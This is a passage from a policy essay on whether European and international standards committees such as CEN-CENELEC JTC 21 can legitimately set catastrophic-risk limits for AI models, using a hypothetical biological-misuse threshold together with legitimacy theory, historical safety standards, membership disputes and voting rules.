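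The committee's reasons would matter too, and standards usually contain no legal statement of reasons. In the ESMA case, the Court relied partly on judges being able to review the agency's measures against the objectives of the law. They could hardly do this for a limit whose only explanation was that the national standards bodies had voted for it. The committee that limited leakage current in medical equipment published its reasons, so a court would have had something to review.

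Judges generally leave complex technical assessments to experts and would be reluctant to cast doubt on a system the EU has used since 1985. But they could reject one limit without condemning the whole system. If the rest of the standard worked without the clause setting that limit, they could annul the citation of that clause alone and leave the test method in place.

The Commission could reduce the risk of losing in court by putting the figure and its reasons into its own request, after the member states' representatives had voted on it. The committee would then only have to write the trial, and anyone who objected to the figure could challenge a decision by a public authority. This would largely answer the objection based on *Meroni*, but it would not settle whether the Commission may decide without Parliament how much catastrophic risk the public should accept.

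## Criteria for judging a private standard-setter

If the EU's judges upheld a citation containing the invented 10-point limit, they would be ruling that the Commission could lawfully delegate the task and had supervised the committee closely enough, but that would not give the people exposed to the danger a good reason to accept the committee's figure. Political scientists discuss such reasons as questions of legitimacy, and many use criteria that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt developed for governments and the EU.

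### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws on Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to find two arguments that could create a moral duty to obey a collective decision one dislikes. Under input legitimacy, or government by the people, a decision should originate in the real preferences of those it binds. Under output legitimacy, or government for the people, it should serve their common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Output legitimacy also means that courts, elections and individual rights should stop officials from serving themselves or abusing a minority.

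Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third criterion, throughput legitimacy, for the process between input and output. It depends on how well that process works, whether the people running it are accountable, and how transparent, inclusive and open to consultation it is. She wrote about the EU, but others have since applied the idea to standards bodies. Volpato and Eliantonio (2024), for example, applied it to Europe's telecommunications standards organisation in *The participation of civil society in ETSI*.

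| Criterion | What a standards body would have to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | People exposed to the risk, or representatives who answer to them, shaped the limit | Companies that the limit regulates supplied most of the experts |
| Throughput | The committee followed its rules, answered comments, gave reasons and declared interests | A member used the procedure to hurt a competitor |
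| Output | The limit prevents harm at a reasonable cost | People were hurt by products that complied |

Scharpf observes that private associations either depend on their members' voluntary compliance or govern "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws. A standard for screw threads depends on voluntary compliance, while an AI standard cited in law is moving towards reliance on the state.

Standards bodies usually base their claim to input legitimacy on consensus. Scharpf rates consensus highly on this criterion because of the Roman maxim that someone who has consented cannot complain of an injury. But only the committee's members have consented. In 1998 he was worried about decisions by one country's voters that harm another country's citizens, such as German interest rates that put French workers out of work. A committee that set a limit on AI help with biological weapons would create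 a wider gap between those who decide and those affected, because a pathogen could reach people whose countries had no expert on the committee.

### Whether one strength can make up for another weakness

According to Schmidt, scholars of the EU often treat good results as making up for thin participation, or the reverse. She argues that throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. The public gives little credit for a well-run process and will not accept bad policy because of it, but a corrupt or biased process discredits both the participation and the results. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, whose scandals over nepotism and contracts overshadowed its successful negotiations on the euro.

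She supports this with theory and examples but does not measure it. Her argument also concerns public perceptions, and most people have never heard of the committees that write standards. A badly run committee might therefore keep its authority for years, at least until something goes wrong.

In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, an article on the euro crisis, Scharpf (2013) wrote that on reflection he would give priority to output legitimacy, arguing that coercion is justified only if it serves the general interest and justice among the governed. He also called elections the most important safeguard of output legitimacy, because voters can remove a government that fails them. Standards committees lack this safeguard, although giving priority to output seems to favour expert committees. A regulator can withdraw the legal advantage it gave a committee's standard, but only after it notices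 the failure.

Even critics of the present system often accept part of the output argument. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz 2023), a report that two European consumer organisations commissioned, starts from the premise that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise.

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, tentatively concludes that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret human rights law and other policy goals. It draws on an analysis of the proposed AI Act and interviews with a small number of experts, many of them from JTC 21's working groups. The paper notes that the EU intends to keep such choices with its own institutions, and the EU's law on boats does so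 by setting maximum noise levels in decibels. A committee of acousticians can then claim output legitimacy for measuring the noise well, without having to claim it for deciding how much noise people living by a lake must put up with.

### Who wins in ISO and IEC

The output argument is strongest if committees simply find the best technical answer. Some sociologists have described ISO and IEC as places where scientists with shared training solve a well-defined problem. On that account, it would hardly matter who attended.

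Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, tested this account against the view, common in international relations, that powerful states get their way, and against their own theory that influence depends on how well a country's standards system fits the international one. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers and experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32% responded, which gave 1,385 observations.

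American and European firms mostly agreed that standard-setting would keep moving to the international level, but 93% of European firms thought standards should be developed there first and foremost, compared with 52% of American firms. First proposals for new ISO and IEC standards differed from existing practice more often for American firms than for European ones. Such different experiences among firms in the same industries suggest that committees were not only looking for the best technical answer.

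Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference to access to information. A European country usually has one national standards body, which is structured like ISO and exists to produce a single national position. The United States has several hundred standards-writing organisations, which compete for members and sales and share news from ISO only with their members. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can change the technical content, 83% of European firms knew about a forthcoming standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms.

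Timing matters because committees settle the scope of a standard first and cannot return to an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright. In explaining their success in changing a draft, 73% of American firms and 79% of European firms rated involvement, and early involvement, as important or very important. In a statistical model controlling for exports, switching costs, past participation and size, European firms were about 7 percentage points more likely than American firms to be "often" involved. Size had no independent effect. Firms seldom asked governments for help, and only 0.2% of American firms often asked the Department of Commerce to act for them.

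*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises the two scholars' larger project, which included surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. American interests tend to prevail in accounting standards, where American institutions are better organised. A theory based only on national power would struggle to explain why the same country wins in one field and loses in the other.

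The survey has limits as evidence about AI. It covered no software companies, relied on firms' own accounts of their influence, and predates what *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* describes as a dramatic increase in China's participation and leadership in ISO and IEC. Because Büthe and Mattli surveyed only firms, their results also cannot show how often the public loses. They note that non-commercial groups tend to be under-represented, that firms pay for most of the people who attend, and that committees may overrule an objection that lacks a technical reason. A delegate who said only that one added attack in 1,000 years was too many could have trouble getting a hearing, because that objection is about values.

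Werle and Iversen (2006), in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, use current examples rather than a survey to examine how standards bodies in information and communication technology respond to doubts about their legitimacy. They argue that even voluntary standards need some democratic legitimacy, and that critics have focused on input, meaning who takes part in setting the standards. The standards bodies instead seek acceptance by producing what varied groups will regard as "good standards". They consider a wider range of values, including social and non-commercial ones, but do not bring in many more of the people who hold those values.

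Telling designers to consider the people they affect can work well when those people can test the result. An engineer told to consider wheelchair users will probably design a better ticket machine, and wheelchair users can then try it and complain. A committee that added "public safety" to its aims and then set an AI threshold for biological-weapon risk would be relying on its own idea of what the public would accept, and the public would have nothing to try out.

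### Boiler explosions

The American boiler code is the best-known example used to justify private standards by their results. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional society, appointed a committee in 1911 and issued its first boiler code in 1915. States gradually wrote the code into law.

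Around 1910, an insurer counted 200 to 300 deaths a year from boiler explosions in the United States. From 1992 to 2001, state inspectors recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, about 13 a year, although the population had roughly tripled. The two counts do not cover quite the same equipment, but a fall of about 95% is too large for differences in record-keeping to explain.

The ASME code was only one reason boiler explosions became less common. Steel improved, welding replaced riveting, insurers inspected boilers, and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The code also built on public rules such as those in Massachusetts, which had set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 with members representing boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. Still, the ASME committee had many failures to learn from, because investigators could examine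 a burst boiler and find the weak part. In Brockton, it was a hidden crack where the edges of the plates overlapped. The code required a stronger kind of joint for the main seams of larger boilers.

The same code was later at the centre of a scandal over procedure. In 1971 the chairman and vice-chairman of an ASME subcommittee drafted a question to their own organisation about a safety device made by a small company, Hydrolevel. The vice-chairman was an executive of Hydrolevel's dominant competitor. The chairman wrote the answer, which suggested that the device violated the code, and the competitor's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

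This was a serious failure of throughput, but the states kept the code. Schmidt's claim that a bad process discredits good results does not fit this case well. By then the code had made boilers safer for decades, and the abuse had distorted one interpretation but left the main safety rules intact.

### Drop-side cribs

A drop-side crib has one side that slides down so that a parent can lift the baby out. If the hardware broke or someone assembled the crib wrongly, the side could come partly loose and leave a gap in which a baby could suffocate or strangle. The American regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), linked drop sides to at least 32 infant deaths between 2000 and 2010. ASTM, a private body, allowed the design in its voluntary standard for most of that time.

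In 2008, after a series of recalls of children's products, Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to replace voluntary standards for cribs and other durable infant products with binding rules at least as strict. ASTM removed drop sides from its standard in December 2009. A year later, the CPSC adopted a mandatory rule based on the revised standard, with some tougher tests. Selling traditional drop-side cribs has been illegal in the United States since June 2011.

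Blaming this failure on private standard-setting alone would be unfair. The federal crib rule of 1973 had also allowed drop sides, and the ASTM committee acted before the regulator did, though Congress was already pressing for change. Congress still kept a role for private standards. If ASTM revises a standard for one of these products, the revision normally becomes the binding rule after 180 days unless the CPSC objects that it does not improve safety.

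In both cases, people learned from deaths what the standard had missed. That is a terrible way to learn, but the deaths were few enough at a time, and their causes clear enough, for a regulator to correct the standard.

### When an American regulator must defer

For most other consumer products, US law turns output legitimacy into a legal test. Under 15 U.S.C. 2056(b), the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own safety standard if compliance with the voluntary standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely. The law also requires the CPSC to monitor whether companies follow the standards it relies on.

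This arrangement is sensible for both sides because industry can keep writing the standard as long as it protects people, and the regulator decides whether it does. Deciding whether a standard protects people "adequately" still requires a judgement about how much risk may remain, but a public agency makes that judgement and a court can review it.

Judging whether a voluntary standard adequately reduces a risk requires good data. In 2022 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that the voluntary standard for window blinds did not adequately reduce the risk of children strangling on the cords of custom-made blinds, and it issued a mandatory rule. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2023, partly because the agency had not disclosed the incident data behind it for public comment.

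If Congress applied the same two conditions to an AI standard on biological risk, a regulator could check compliance fairly easily, since only a dozen or so major developers have published frameworks for extreme risks. But "substantial" compliance would protect people much less than it does with cribs. If 95% of cribs follow a good standard, most babies sleep safely, whereas someone planning an attack can look for the model from the one developer that does not follow the AI standard.

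### Risks with no accident record

The first condition would be much harder to satisfy. If harmful events happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The table applies this formula to the boilers, the cribs and the hypothetical model from earlier that adds one biological attack every 250 years, assuming in each case that a new standard has had no effect.

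| Harm | Events a year if the standard achieves nothing | Chance of two years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions around 1910 | About 500 | Practically zero |
| Deaths linked to drop-side cribs | About 3 | About 1 in 400 |
| Attacks added by the invented AI model | 0.004 | More than 99% |

Two years without an incident would have been strong evidence that a crib standard worked. Even ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence that the AI standard worked, because there is about a 96% chance of that happening even if the standard is useless. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the rate of added attacks was below one in 1,000 years, a regulator would need about 3,000 years without one.

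When engineers cannot wait for accidents to show how often they happen, they estimate the frequency from the failure rates of a system's parts. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the failure rates of valves, pumps and operators to estimate the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 part of the core at Three Mile Island melted, when American power reactors had run for a combined total of fewer than 1,000 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was less than 5%. That does not prove the estimate wrong, and the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator mistakes of the sort that caused the accident. But the study could at least draw on records of valves and pumps, while an AI committee would mostly have to guess how many attackers there are.

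Trials with novices support a committee's choice of limit only if one already accepts its assumptions about attackers and tolerable risk. The committee's claim to output legitimacy would therefore rest on trust in its judgement, which the claim was supposed to justify.

A legislature or regulator would have no better accident record, and its members would know less biology, so the committee might do better if judged on output alone. But voters can remove legislators whose choice they reject, even if no one can prove it wrong, and Schmidt's argument suggests that a careful procedure would not provide an equivalent check on a committee. The difference matters less for the test method, because two laboratories can run the same trial on the same model and compare results within months.

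## Who takes part in drafting

Without an accident record to base a limit on, a committee would have to justify the limit partly by who chose it. Nobody has asked JTC 21 to set a catastrophic-risk threshold, but it is the European committee most likely to be asked, and campaigners and officials have argued about its membership since the start of 2025.

### How an expert gets a seat

An expert who wants to work on JTC 21's drafts usually starts by joining the committee that mirrors JTC 21 at their national standards body. A German engineer would apply to DIN and a French one to AFNOR. National bodies aim for a balance of interests on these committees, but they mostly have to choose among the people who volunteer.

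The fee for joining a standards committee varies by country. BSI doesn't charge its committee members. AFNOR charges organisations that take part, though a 2009 French decree exempts small firms, trade unions, and approved consumer and environmental groups.

An expert's time usually costs much more than the fee. To use invented figures, if an expert spends one day a week on the committee for 46 weeks a year, and each day costs their employer €600, the seat costs €27,600 a year before travel. EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to adoption, so at that rate a seat for the whole process would have cost over €80,000. A large AI developer can easily justify that. A charity would have to pay for it from donations, and a university lecturer would probably have to give up research time.

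The four Annex III organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, send representatives directly to JTC 21. The representatives can attend and comment but not vote.

### Where influence lies

Each draft has an editor who writes the text that others comment on. Suppose the editor of a biological-risk standard writes a 10-point limit into the first version. A delegate who prefers 5 points then has to propose new wording and persuade the group to accept it. If the editor had started with 5, the delegates who wanted 10 would have had to persuade the group instead. The firms that Büthe and Mattli surveyed also thought early involvement mattered a great deal.

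The chair of a working group, called a convenor, sets the agenda and judges when the group has reached agreement. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, chairs the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Convenors must stay neutral, so the role does not let small firms decide the text, but it is evidence that large companies do not control the whole committee.

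Attendance matters because the experts at a meeting settle most of the comments there. An expert with one day a week for the work could not have followed all the disputed comments on the risk management standard. Participation narrowed further when a small group took over the most delayed drafts.

National bodies vote on the whole text at the end, and the votes of larger countries count for more. A national body that disliked only the 10-point limit would have to either accept it or reject a long document that industry had been waiting for. Members of the public can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has a complete draft and has usually spent years on it.

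### The 2022 amendment

The EU's last reform to curb corporate influence focused on votes. Its main target was ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which companies can join directly. Larger companies paid more and had more votes. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies that represent whole groups of stakeholders. It also worried about undue influence from outside Europe in fields such as cybersecurity.

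Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 amended the 2012 regulation on standardisation in response. Where the Commission has asked for a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now take three decisions:

- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to start a new project needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard

According to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022), the Commission argued that national bodies are best placed to consult a balanced range of stakeholders and to respect EU values.

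The amendment changed little for JTC 21, because the national bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC already took these decisions. It did not change the drafting process either. A company that lost its vote at ETSI can still employ the editor of a standard, send experts to the working group, and sit on the national committee that decides how its country will vote. A multinational with offices in several countries can sit on several national committees.

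The three decisions are still worth protecting. National bodies could refuse a request to set a catastrophic-risk limit on the ground that the decision is political, and no company could outvote them. But these powers are too blunt to correct one bad number in a mostly good draft.

### Two counts of the same committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, a study of JTC 21. It found that 55% of the 143 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. The group had to work out who employed each member because the committee's list doesn't include employers.

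The European Commission relies on a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the committee's experts in March 2025. It asked about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

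| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| Who assigned people to groups | Campaigners outside the committee | The experts, in their own answers |
| Where consultants belong | With companies | Unclear, though some could have answered as "independents" |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or independent |
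| Main gap | People whose employer is hard to trace | The Commission gave no response rate or share for each group |

Classifying a few people differently could account for the apparent contradiction between the two results. If 55% of 143 members came from companies or consultancies, that was 78 or 79 people, and moving seven or eight of them into another group would leave just under half. A committee of this kind could easily have eight self-employed consultants. A consultant who advises AI companies but has no employer could honestly answer "independent", while campaigners could just as reasonably group the same person with those companies.

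Selective replies may also have skewed the questionnaire's results. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group that ran it, and experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer. Membership may also have changed between the two counts. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns on this subject and the Commission was answering a complaint from it, so neither source is neutral.

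Even on the Commission's figures, companies could be by far the largest single group, because the "more than half" combines four other groups. A civil servant, a trade unionist, a professor and a freelance consultant have no particular reason to agree, while employees of AI providers share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow.

Neither count shows who edited the drafts, how many hours each person gave, whose comments the groups accepted, or whether a professor's laboratory depends on a company's money. A better study would trace each disputed clause to the person who proposed it and to that person's employer. This would require both the committee's records and a list of affiliations.

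### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS convenes. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must make sure the people who write them work openly. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

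European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position she thought hard to reconcile with recent judgments such as *James Elliott*.

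The standards bodies' code of conduct commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent when they use information from the work that is not in the official minutes. The code doesn't stop experts from disclosing their own role, or CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of participants. A separate rule keeps working documents among the bodies that take part in the work, and the Commission had said that it could not share the minutes widely because of copyright and data protection. So outsiders have no official record of who argued for what.

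There is a good case for some privacy in drafting. An engineer may admit that a test would miss a fault in their own company's product only if the remark won't be published. Experts on biological weapons might need more privacy than most, for their safety and because some details would help an attacker. But these are much stronger reasons to conceal who said what than to conceal who took part.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. The platform belongs to CEN and ISO, and the Commission treats the minutes as CEN and CENELEC's documents, although five officials in its AI Act unit can log in to JTC 21's folders. The Commission also argued that the public has no overriding interest in drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of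 EU law only when the Commission cites it, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

The campaigners had also proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude anyone who worked for an AI provider. That is a strong argument against the conflict rule, but not against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission wrote only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their members sell standards, and it is hard to imagine a customer refusing to buy one because its drafters' employers were public. The commercial argument is stronger against publishing minutes and working papers, which may contain much of the text that the members later sell.

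In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee and what it had done to make the process inclusive, but she considered transparency unresolved. She noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

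On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent and to make sure that the standards organisations act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding, but EU institutions usually have to explain themselves if they refuse. The Commission had proposed a wider reform of European standardisation in October, and by the time of her request it had also cited EN 18286, so at least one AI standard already had legal effect. People affected by EN 18286 still have no official list of its drafters' employers.

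### The case for industry's central place

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that industry's role is central because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists with industrial experience, and because companies are the main users of those specifications.

Drafting committees need the technical knowledge of company staff even more for the most capable AI models than for ordinary software. AI companies have run many of the trials that compare how novices perform with and without a model, and their staff know which designs fail. An engineer who has run such a trial could warn a committee that participants drop out of long laboratory studies, or that a model may have seen the test questions during training. A committee without such people might write a test that no laboratory could carry out.

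In many industries, the companies that use a standard check one another. Companies that buy steel pipes want strong ones and companies that sell them want ones that are cheap to make, so a committee containing only businesses can still set a safe standard. A limit on how much AI models may help with biological weapons would have no such buyers pushing for safety. Customers want a capable model, and most of them would bear no more of the risk than anyone else. Small firms that build products on the largest models might even prefer a lax limit, because strict safeguards could make those models less useful to them.

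The number of companies with first-hand knowledge is also small, and their employees would be writing a rule for their own employers. Barring them would waste their knowledge, so a sensible committee would consult them about the test and ask someone else to edit the clause that sets the limit.

### Paying for the other side of the table

The EU tries to offset industry's advantage by funding the Annex III organisations. The figures below are the European Commission's yearly averages and cover all of each organisation's standards work, including work unrelated to AI.

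| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group, and started a task force on AI and consumers in 2025 |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions |
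| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups |

The four grants total about €4.2 million a year. At the invented cost of €27,600 a seat, ETUC's whole grant would pay for 13 experts across all the committees that affect workers, if ETUC spent none of it on offices, meetings with members or reports to the Commission. The largest grant goes to a business organisation, so the EU's support for groups outside industry is closer to €2.6 million.

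The Commission's evaluation of the system, published in June 2025, found that EU money mostly covered these organisations' costs and that their funding and activity had grown. It also found that they still struggled with the length and expense of the work, the governance of standards bodies, and a shortage of people with the right skills. These findings are compatible because a grant can cover an organisation's current work and still be too small for the additional work it ought to do.

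The Commission also names other groups that attend: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews algorithms. Their work suits the high-risk rules, which are largely about people whom a system might treat unfairly in a school, a workplace or a benefits office.

### Who is missing when the risk falls on everyone

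The Annex III categories come from product law, where the people at risk are often those who buy a product or work with it, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack might have done neither. ANEC could speak for the model's customers, and ETUC for the nurses and laboratory staff who would face an epidemic first. ECOS has the most relevant experience because it works on pollution, which also harms people who had no part in causing it, but it is the least active of the four in JTC 21.

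The committee would also need other specialists. Epidemiologists know how far an outbreak could spread, and biosecurity experts know which laboratory steps usually stop an amateur. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to take part in JTC 21, and health agencies would be an obvious choice. Security services probably know the most about who is trying to build biological weapons, but they could hardly share classified information with a committee whose members come from dozens of organisations and many countries. This is a serious problem for any limit based on the number of likely attackers.

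People outside Europe would have no vote in JTC 21, although a European limit could affect which models companies release worldwide. Moving the work to ISO and IEC would help only somewhat, because fewer than a third of ISO's members vote in SC 42, and countries without an AI industry have the least reason to pay for a seat.

One remedy would be a fifth Annex III organisation for public safety. The present criteria would make this difficult, because such an organisation has to be non-profit and needs a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of the member states. Trade unions and consumer groups have national branches with many members, whereas most non-profits that work on catastrophic AI risk have a few dozen staff and a handful of donors, and nobody elected them to speak for the public. Some of their experts have worked for AI developers or hope to.

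Even so, such an organisation could help improve the test. Its experts could insist that the trial include a version of the model without refusals, or notice that the novices had too little time to learn the procedure. They could help much less in deciding whether one added attack in 1,000 years is tolerable, because they would know no better than the industry delegates what the public would accept.

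## Whether consensus procedures suit contested risk judgments

Even if epidemiologists, biosecurity experts and a public-safety organisation joined JTC 21, the committee would still have to produce one text from their conflicting views on a limit. Standards bodies do this by consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, and members also vote formally.

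### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC have replaced their shared rulebook and its separate supplements with a single edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), which applies from 5 October 2026 according to a letter ISO sent its members (ISO, 2026). CEN and CENELEC have their own rules (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The European column below covers standards that the Commission has requested and for which CEN runs the vote.

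| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot; two thirds of the committee members voting must approve, and at least five must supply experts in a committee as large as SC 42 | Weighted vote; at least five members must commit to take part |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text; national bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | A working group writes successive drafts for the committee |
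| Consensus | The chair judges whether it exists; a two-thirds vote can settle doubts | The chair judges whether it exists; a majority vote can settle doubts |
| Enquiry | 12 weeks; two thirds of committee members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 to 16 weeks of public comment, with a vote; 55% of members voting, representing 65% of the population |
| Final vote | 6 weeks, same thresholds | 8 weeks, same thresholds |

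Each country has one vote in ISO. CEN weights votes by population and counts them twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). If the 29 approve a standard, CEN adopts it whatever the result among all 34. If it passes only among all 34, CEN's *Voting policy* calls it "pending", and the 29 decide in a final weighted vote if discussion fails. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes.

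### Opposition and appeals

The chair can set aside an objection long before any vote. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as "concerned" and whether an important part of them still objects. If so, it must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the leadership may record the objection and proceed. This is reasonable when a consumer group dislikes the shape of a connector, but much harder to defend when the group is the only one representing people who could die because a limit is too lax.

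A national body can appeal within eight weeks if it thinks a committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a draft must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation. A dispute over how many deaths to risk would surely qualify. The appeal can go to the parent committee, then the technical management board, and then the council board, whose decision is final. None of these bodies is a court or a health authority. The committee continues its work during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. A charity cannot appeal in its own name. In Europe, CENELEC lists a Board of Appeal among its bodies, and a pending appeal delays the last step after a successful final vote.

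### The WTO's six principles

The ISO/IEC rules are meant to safeguard six principles that a World Trade Organization committee adopted in 2000. Transparency means that interested parties in every WTO member should be able to see proposals and have time to comment. Openness means that bodies from all members may join without discrimination. Impartiality and consensus require a procedure that favours no supplier, country or region. Effectiveness and relevance mean that standards should respond to regulatory needs, markets and science. Coherence means that they should not duplicate or contradict other international standards. The sixth principle, the development dimension, is that standards bodies should help developing countries take part.

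The principles matter because WTO rules tell governments to base technical regulations on international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If ISO adopted the 10-point limit, a country that preferred 5 points might have to defend its choice in a trade dispute. These rules cover goods, and it is unsettled whether they would apply to an AI model that a company offers online.

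A committee could satisfy all six principles and still choose a bad limit. The principles were written to stop countries from using standards to block foreign products, so they protect suppliers and governments that want to take part. They do not require a committee to find out whether the people exposed to a danger accept it.

### A vote on the 10-point limit

Suppose JTC 21 put the invented limit of 10 percentage points on novices' added success into a draft, and all 29 national bodies from the European Economic Area voted. The German and French bodies think the limit too strict. The Dutch body thinks it too lax and wants 5 points. (The positions are invented, but the populations are those CEN uses for 2026.)

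| Draft | Against | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point limit | Germany, France, Netherlands | 26 of 29 | 62.7% | Fails |
| 10-point limit, with the Netherlands abstaining | Germany, France | 26 of 28 | 65.3% | Passes |
| "The organisation shall define its criteria for acceptable risk" | Netherlands | 28 of 29 | 96.1% | Passes |

The limit fails although 26 countries support it, because opponents who want opposite things all vote against it. If the other five CEN members also supported it, the wider count would reach 73%, but the votes of the 29 would still decide the result. By voting against a limit of 10 points, the Dutch body helps defeat the only limit on offer, which gives the committee good reason to propose a text without one. The Dutch body would have done better to abstain. It cannot vote yes on condition that the limit becomes 5,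 since CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* allows members only to approve, disapprove or abstain.

Once CEN adopts the vague text, the Dutch body must publish it as a Dutch standard and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. The Dutch body could not have published a stricter standard earlier, because members agree to a "standstill" on a subject while a European standard is being prepared.

SC 42 would face the same problem under different rules. If all 49 of its voting members voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would defeat a draft. Eight members who found the limit too strict and five who found it too lax could block a text that the other 36 supported. Without the limit, the eight would have no reason to object, and the draft would pass by 44 votes to 5.

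ISO also ignores a vote against a draft if no technical comment accompanies it. A delegation that finds a limit too strict can easily cite measurement error, but one that thinks the limit would allow too many deaths may have only a moral reason. If the delegation and the committee's leadership can't agree on whether its comment is technical, the technical management board takes up the matter. If ISO excluded the five votes from members who wanted a stricter limit, the draft would pass by 36 votes to 8, and the 10-point limit would stand.

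A committee that expects this result may leave the limit out from the start. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) studied the European system, interviewed JTC 21 experts, and concluded that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. She warned that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthy AI might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. She last updated her thesis in March 2025, so later drafts of the standard may be more specific.

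### Where agreement helps everyone

Consensus works well when any common answer is better than none. In 1964 ISO approved freight containers 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet long. The two leading American container lines, which used 24-foot and 35-foot boxes, complained, but they could still buy boxes of the approved sizes, which ports and railways around the world would be equipped to handle. Losing the argument did them limited harm, and everyone could see the gain from a common standard.

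Laboratories that disagree about a test can repeat it. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require companies to supply a ready-made testing environment so that outsiders can repeat an evaluation. An expert who doubted a result could then check it instead of relying on the company's word.

If members of a standards committee disagree over whether to accept one added attack in 1,000 years or one in 100,000, they could settle on one in 10,000, but that figure would only be a bargain between them. Such bargaining is legitimate in a parliament, where the people bearing the risk have elected the bargainers, but in a standards committee the outcome would depend on which national bodies happened to have votes to trade.

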